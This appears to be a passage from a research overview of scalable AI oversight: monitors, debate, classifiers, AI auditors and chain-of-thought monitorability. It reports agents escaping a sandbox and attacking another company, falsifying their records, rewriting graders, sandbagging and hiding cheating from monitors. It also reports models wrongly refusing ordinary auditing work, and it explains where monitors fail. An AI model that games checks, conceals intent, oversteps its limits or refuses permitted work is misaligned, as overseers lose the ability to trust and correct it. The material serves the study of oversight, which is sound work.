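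Whoever writes the rule also has to anticipate where a leak will appear. When monitors compared only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks there but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they flagged any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean conversations, because the chatbot's wording varies from run to run. Giving monitors a second run and a rule also didn't work reliably for sycophancy, where a model agrees with whatever the user believes. Monitors averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

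Xu concludes that the shortfall is mostly not a matter of capability. This is convincing for the invisible leaks, since a more capable monitor would still lack the information it needs, but less so for the obvious ones. Noticing without a hint that a blood type isn't an address is arguably a capability, and newer models might do it unprompted. Sixteen points of that gap also remained after the hint. The study has one author, uses invented conversations and includes none of the leading models of 2026. Still, it shows that giving a monitor a better comparison can help more than replacing it with a larger model.

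### What a monitor gains from the generator's reasoning

Developers can also give a monitor the generator's written reasoning. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described reasoning as a valuable but fragile way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI has also said that reading the reasoning helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour.

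A small monitor may be able to use a generator's reasoning even when the generator is far larger. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, staged negotiations over a used car. The seller had information that the car needed a repair costing about $6,000 and instructions to hide this, while the buyer had only public information and the asking price of $12,600. A monitor with 2 billion parameters read the seller's reasoning and messages, and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. The sellers ranged from a model the same size as the monitor to the far larger Kimi K2.6.

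Buyers walked away more often when they had the monitor. But the weaker buyers often failed to respond to an alert with a fair counter-offer and still accepted bad deals, so the buyer's capability matters too. Sellers who knew about the monitor changed their behaviour but didn't stop hiding the fault. The experiment doesn't measure the monitor's recall, because Coffey and colleagues checked only a sample of 60 alerts and none of the messages that the monitor didn't flag. It also doesn't show how much access to the reasoning helped the monitor, because the monitor always had that access.

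OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, come closer to isolating that value. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong essay, reports that the tests compare monitors that see only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or the full context. For example, if a monitor caught 60 of 100 violations from the actions alone and 85 from the full context, the extra information would add 25 percentage points of recall.

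These tests measure monitorability, or how far a model's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths even when monitors saw the full context rather than only the reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

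Part of the concern comes from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI says Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions in its alignment evaluations overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count is reassuring only if the monitoring missed no more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, and the fall in monitorability makes this harder to assume. OpenAI warns, in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be read alongside the limits of its monitoring.

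Comparing one pair of models can't show that greater capability causes lower monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak relationship between the two in small open models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and its direction changed between tasks. For the larger model, monitorability rose with capability on programming problems but fell on maths. Models this small may behave differently from Astra, but the result is a reason to measure monitorability for each new model instead of predicting it from general ability.

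### Debate before a weaker judge

In theory, debate lets a weak judge oversee much stronger models if the debaters can find each other's mistakes. Two papers from 2024 tested this with language models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues) had stronger models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped weaker judges, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) also tested tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, such as maths and programming, and found that debate helped little or not at all on these. Part of the benefit in the first paper may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

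#### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model solves a problem and argues for its answer. The same model, in the role of critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the strong model argues for its answer without a critic.

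The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judges' score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall separately for correct and wrong answers and averages the two results, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
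| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes are indistinguishable from zero. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, but was still clear.

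The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't predict these results. The first two pairs had almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only the first benefited. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. When the critic named an input on which a program failed, for example, a good judge worked through that input. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judges checked far less after reading the critique, reporting the critic's disagreement without verifying it.

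In the successful pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and the rate at which they rejected right answers hardly changed. Accepting fewer wrong answers helps training, since each acceptance teaches the generator to repeat the mistake. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provides most of the benefit with less computation.

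Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs can't establish a general rule. The two conditions also always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Developers can still measure both conditions before relying on a critic, which makes them more useful than a comparison of model sizes.

#### The same debates before different judges

To see how much the judge matters, researchers can keep the debaters the same. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides of debates about 100 specific claims in science and technology. The judges were people without expertise in the subjects and eight models that Carro and colleagues considered weaker than the debaters. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. These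 are the results for people and for six of the models:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

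The other two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also became less accurate, though not clearly so. A very weak judge may therefore be less accurate after a debate than before it. But these models differ in their training as well as their size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The title's contrast between people and models also needs qualifying, because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the topic, while the models in the table started with their existing knowledge. People's accuracy began below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only modestly above it. The models began with far more correct answers, so more of their answers could change from right to wrong.

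In a more comparable test, the instructions gave each model a true belief in half the cases and a false one in the other half, which brought its starting accuracy to about 50%. Accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some weaker models can therefore benefit, though less than people did. Models that started with a false belief mostly kept it. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly in only 20.2% of these cases, up from 3.5%.

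Using several judges helped people more than models. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than panels of three, but discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checks the result. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that a weak judge can follow an agreed chain of reasoning more easily than it can choose between two skilled opponents.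 However, the result comes from one pair of advisers and depends on those advisers not agreeing on a falsehood.

#### Debate as a source of training rewards

In all these experiments the debaters stay fixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead used a weak judge's verdicts to train a stronger model on competition maths problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and solved about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model, from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it.

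When the judge read only the generator's solution, the generator learned to exploit the judge's errors. Rewards kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less accurate and the generator solved fewer problems. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution and gained whatever reward the generator lost. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the generator kept its improvement.

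| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between a weak judge and an answer key. The greater stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because without an answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

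The generator began exploiting errors sooner when the judge was even weaker, but letting the generator reply to the critic offset this. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, which is compatible with this result because they tested finished models rather than training.

A strong critic can help a weak judge, but only if the rules keep it from exploiting the judge. In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

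### The experiments side by side

The studies measure the capability gap in different ways, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Capability gap | Task | Information given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | 400 points of general rating, extrapolated from smaller gaps | Four oversight games | The conversation, debate or program | Success of 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, with the best number of steps |
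| Xu | Nine monitors of differing ability, with no set gap | Detecting another customer's data | One conversation | 60.9% when every leak was obvious, against a possible 100% |
| Xu | The same nine monitors with a second run, six of them with the true value | The same, with invisible leaks | A comparison rule, plus a second run or the true value | 90.0% with a second run, 100% with the true value |
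| Coffey and colleagues | Monitor with 2 billion parameters, sellers from that size up to Kimi K2.6 | Detecting a hidden fault in a car sale | The seller's reasoning and messages | Buyers walked away more often, but weaker ones still accepted bad deals |
| OpenAI | Not the variable tested | Detecting misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning, actions or full context | Lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol |
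| Elasky and colleagues | Judge solves 8.5 to 50 percentage points fewer problems | Judging programs and puzzle answers | The problem, the answer and a critic's argument | Clear gains for three pairs of models, none for two |
| Carro and colleagues | People and eight weaker models judge Claude Opus 4.5 | Choosing between two scientific claims | A debate | People rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and models had mixed results |
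| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* | Three levels of judge with the same two advisers | Judging the advisers' answers | A jointly resolved disagreement instead of a debate | 6.3% better for the weakest judge, 3.7% and 2.8% worse for stronger ones |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judges a model of the larger Flash class | Training on competition maths | The solution and a short critique | 74.7% accuracy, against 72.6% without the critic |

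## Errors, shared blind spots and cost of monitors in use

In most of the experiments on capability gaps, faults were common. They are rare in ordinary use, which lowers the monitor's precision, sometimes much further than in the example of the flawed programs.

If AI agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, a monitor with 98% recall and a 1% false alarm rate catches 98 of the harmful actions. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 98 of its 10,097 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 1%. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all.

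Perfect recall would catch only two more of the 100 harmful actions, and precision would still be about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless action in 10,000. A rate that low is also hard to verify. A test on 1,000 harmless actions would most likely produce no false alarms whether the true rate was 0.01% or 0.05%, but at 0.05% only about one alarm in six would be real.

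### A cheap filter and a stronger reviewer

The usual solution is to use two monitors. A filter that takes little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger reviewer, which decides whether to raise an alarm. Suppose the monitor in the example is the filter, and the reviewer raises an alarm for 95% of the harmful actions it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. About 93 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones then reach a person, so precision rises from 1% to 48%, while recall falls from 98% to 93%.

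If the reviewer costs 100 times as much per action as the filter, using the two together would also cost only about one-fiftieth as much as reviewing every action.

The reviewer can't catch harmful actions that the filter misses, so developers usually set the filter to flag many actions and use the reviewer to remove the false alarms. This works only if the reviewer can distinguish the false alarms from the harmful actions. The harmless actions it receives are the ones that look most harmful, and its false alarm rate on those may be much higher than on ordinary ones. If it upheld 30% of them instead of 1%, about 3,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 3%.

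OpenAI uses such a system on its own models during training and testing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An unresolved false alarm therefore delays research as well as taking up a reviewer's time. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models.

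OpenAI also ran its new monitors on the records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents left their sandbox and broke into another company's systems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was an easy test, because OpenAI knew what had happened and had expanded the system in response. A case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how many false alarms the staff handle.

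By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external uses, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It relies most heavily on sandboxes and monitors during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and it doesn't count on any single safeguard to work.

### Classifiers trained against attackers

Many filters are classifiers, models that only score how likely a text is to be harmful. Some users try to get past these filters, so developers look for inputs that fool the classifier and add those inputs to its training data.

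An early study, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), used a deliberately simple task. A generator added one sentence to the opening of a story, and a classifier was meant to reject any sentence that injured a character. Over three rounds, the researchers collected injurious sentences that the classifier had accepted and trained it on them. Contractors wrote some of these examples by hand and others with a tool that suggested changes of wording, and a language model produced the rest by paraphrasing.

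Contractors working without the tool needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure before this training and 44 minutes after it. With the tool, the time rose from 13 to 26 minutes. The remaining failures were less blatant, but people could still find them. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed about 0.2% of injuries both before and after the training. A test on ordinary text would therefore have shown no benefit, even though the classifier now took people about twice as long to fool.

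The classifier also rejected about 25% of harmless sentences. This did little damage because the generator could write another sentence, and raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. The same rejection rate would be a serious problem in a chatbot, which would refuse a quarter of its users' harmless questions.

#### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built classifiers to keep its chatbot, Claude, from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules allow explaining school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and other automated steps translate and rephrase them and add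 attempts to evade the rules. One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

The main concern was the universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one for a prototype and failed, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests of a later, more practical version, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts to misuse it, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. People eventually found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty programme, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

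The successor system reads each answer together with the request, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first did this with a single classifier and then looked for cheaper designs:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
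|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Simple arithmetic accounts for the last saving. In the third system, the small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If reading everything with the larger classifier costs 1, this system costs

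0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

More than three quarters of that computation goes to the small classifier, because it processes all traffic. The fourth system replaces it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. A probe can take about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate model with 4 billion parameters, so it adds close to zero. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

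Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost and has a refusal rate of 0.05%, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the older design in the table, which refused 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's rate by running it on a month of real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate includes both wrongful and justified refusals.

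There is only weak evidence that the final system is also the hardest to defeat. People found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the third system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so chance could explain the difference. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% are figures for different tasks. Anthropic's classifiers check a conversation for a few kinds of dangerous content, while OpenAI's investigators have to work out whether a long series of actions amounts to misconduct, even though each action may look normal.

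### Using AI to read the records

People often need to find out afterwards what agents did. In an extreme case in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had coordinated through a message board that they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

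For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board. Nobody could read all of it in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The report puts the cost at roughly $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits. That is about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for analysing the message board.

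METR calls these analysis agents "often-unreliable" and gives three reasons for caution:

- **Undetected errors.** One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The investigators took some time to notice such mistakes, and they expect that others remain.
- **Bias.** The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem.
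- **Possible deception.** The investigators didn't catch an analysis agent lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

Some agents under investigation had also falsified parts of their own records. A search by the analysis agents found 96 such transcripts but missed several others that the investigators knew about, so the true number is probably higher.

The investigators checked what they could. For instance, they tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. But the agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to follow. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that the investigation could not have been done this fast without the agents.

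#### Testing the auditors

These doubts led Hall and Thompson (2026) to measure how well models audit other models in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. They used MALT, a collection of transcripts in which leading models attempt METR's software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled a subset of the transcripts for misbehaviour. Some contain reward hacking, as when OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that it always passed. Others contain sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. METR staged most of the sandbagging by telling the model to do badly and then editing that instruction out of its written reasoning.

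Hall and Thompson tested GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as auditors. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Cases like o3's are relatively easy to catch because the plan was written out in the model's reasoning. The sandbagging figure may not hold for models that sandbag without being told to.

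A false alarm rate of 5% is also high for rare events. If 100 out of a million actions were harmful, an auditor with 80% recall would raise 80 real alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suited to jobs where nearly every case matters, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

An estimate of that kind doesn't require anyone to know which alarms are real:

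share that misbehaves = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

If an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate flags 12.5% of transcripts, about 10% contain misbehaviour. Estimating misbehaviour from the flag rate in this way works well when misbehaviour is common. When it occurs once in 10,000 actions, the auditor flags 5.0075% of them, and almost all of those flags are false alarms. Mismeasuring the false alarm rate as 4.99% instead of 5% would then more than double the estimate.

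Investigating an incident from scratch is harder than labelling transcripts. *How good are slop vestigators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test based on a report by human investigators about another message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on a little-known German wiki. Twelve models received the logs and had up to two hours to explain what had happened. Their scores depended mostly on how many of the investigators' 38 main findings they reported, and partly on the quality of their summaries. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used, scored 48.6%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%.

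The test somewhat understates what the models can find, because it limited reports to 3,000 words. With 5,000 words, Astra covered 6 percentage points more of the findings. But the models had an advantage over METR's investigators because they received a fixed set of data, while the investigators had to notice that their first set was incomplete and ask for more.

Human reviewers can make up for some of these weaknesses by using a monitor's scores to choose which transcripts to read. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, an automated auditor had to identify three models that researchers had made into saboteurs. It exposed only one by itself. A person found the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most worrying.

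Some models can't monitor other models' outputs because their safeguards stop them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label Hall and Thompson's transcripts, and the newer Fable 5.1 refused every request in the test with the wiki logs. METR's investigators had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off the classifiers that block cybersecurity requests. Wrongful refusals can make oversight harder, and they leave fewer models to choose from when an investigator wants an auditor unrelated to the models under investigation.

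### When monitors share blind spots

A second monitor helps only with errors that the first one doesn't make. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they are identical copies that always give the same verdict, both miss 10%, and the second adds nothing but cost. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

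where m is each monitor's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, both miss 5.5%. The second monitor then catches less than half of what the first one missed, instead of nine tenths.

Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to share errors. A monitor that is a copy of the generator may also favour the generator's work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models scored their own texts higher than other texts that people considered equally good. The models could often recognise their own writing, and training them to recognise it better strengthened the preference.

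METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse what the agents involved in the attack had done, although about 5% of those agents were running on Sol. Sol often judged in the agents' favour, but METR didn't run the same analysis with another company's model, so the result may only reflect a tendency to accept whatever it reads.

The test with the wiki logs came closer to separating these explanations. OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to trace the message board to an AI company, which could look like loyalty to their maker. The researchers replaced "OpenAI" and "GPT" in the logs with "Anthropic" and "Claude". OpenAI's models still tended not to name a company, and the researchers found no statistically significant loyalty. One reader of the post objected that a model might recognise its own style of writing, which changing the names wouldn't hide. Even if there is no loyalty, several models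 from one company overlooked the same thing, so a team that used only those models would probably have missed it however many copies it ran.

Different kinds of monitor may therefore be more useful together than several of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe reads the guarded model's internal activity, so it isn't independent of that model, but its errors differ from a separate classifier's because it uses different information. In *The Oversight Gap*, the extra information from a second run of the same request similarly helped monitors find invisible leaks.

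### What happens when the monitor becomes part of training

A generator trained with rewards from a monitor may learn to hide its misbehaviour, as with the discriminator for deception. This risk is greatest for monitors that read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers.

A model's reasoning is informative partly because developers usually don't reward or penalise it directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that it may therefore contain things that training discourages a model from showing in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. In an OpenAI experiment reported in *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o monitored a more capable agent during training and was very effective at detecting reward hacking in programming tasks. It did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

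Suppose that developers penalise whatever this monitor catches. An honest attempt at a task gets an average reward of 0.6. Cheating gets a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 1 if the monitor catches it. The monitor catches 90% of cheating when the reasoning mentions the plan to cheat and 20% when it doesn't.

| What the generator does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
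| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cheats and leaves it out | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects makes hidden cheating the model's best choice and open cheating its worst. If training settles on hidden cheating, the monitor's recall falls from 90% to 20%, and the number of alarms falls with it, which looks like an improvement. Without the penalty, cheating is still rewarded but hiding it brings no advantage, so developers can use the monitor to find the cheating and repair the task that allowed it. OpenAI found in experiments that strong training pressure on the chain of thought can teach models to conceal their intentions while they continue to misbehave.

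OpenAI's published practice follows this reasoning. On 29 September 2026, it issued guidelines for reinforcement learning that advise against showing automated graders a model's chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. To deal with cheating, the guidelines instead advise developers to remove faulty tasks from the training data, adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test, and run a separate live monitor that can alert a person and pause the run. Graders still judge the model's actions and outputs, so the model can still gain by hiding faults there. The rule protects only the chain of thought, where those faults may still show.

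Developers have struggled to keep chains of thought hidden from graders during training. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some of its training runs. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. Anthropic reported that a similar error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation during Claude Mythos's training. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for taking so long to notice it.

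Developers can also make reasoning easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its misbehaviour is easier to detect. OpenAI calls the extra computation this takes a monitorability tax.
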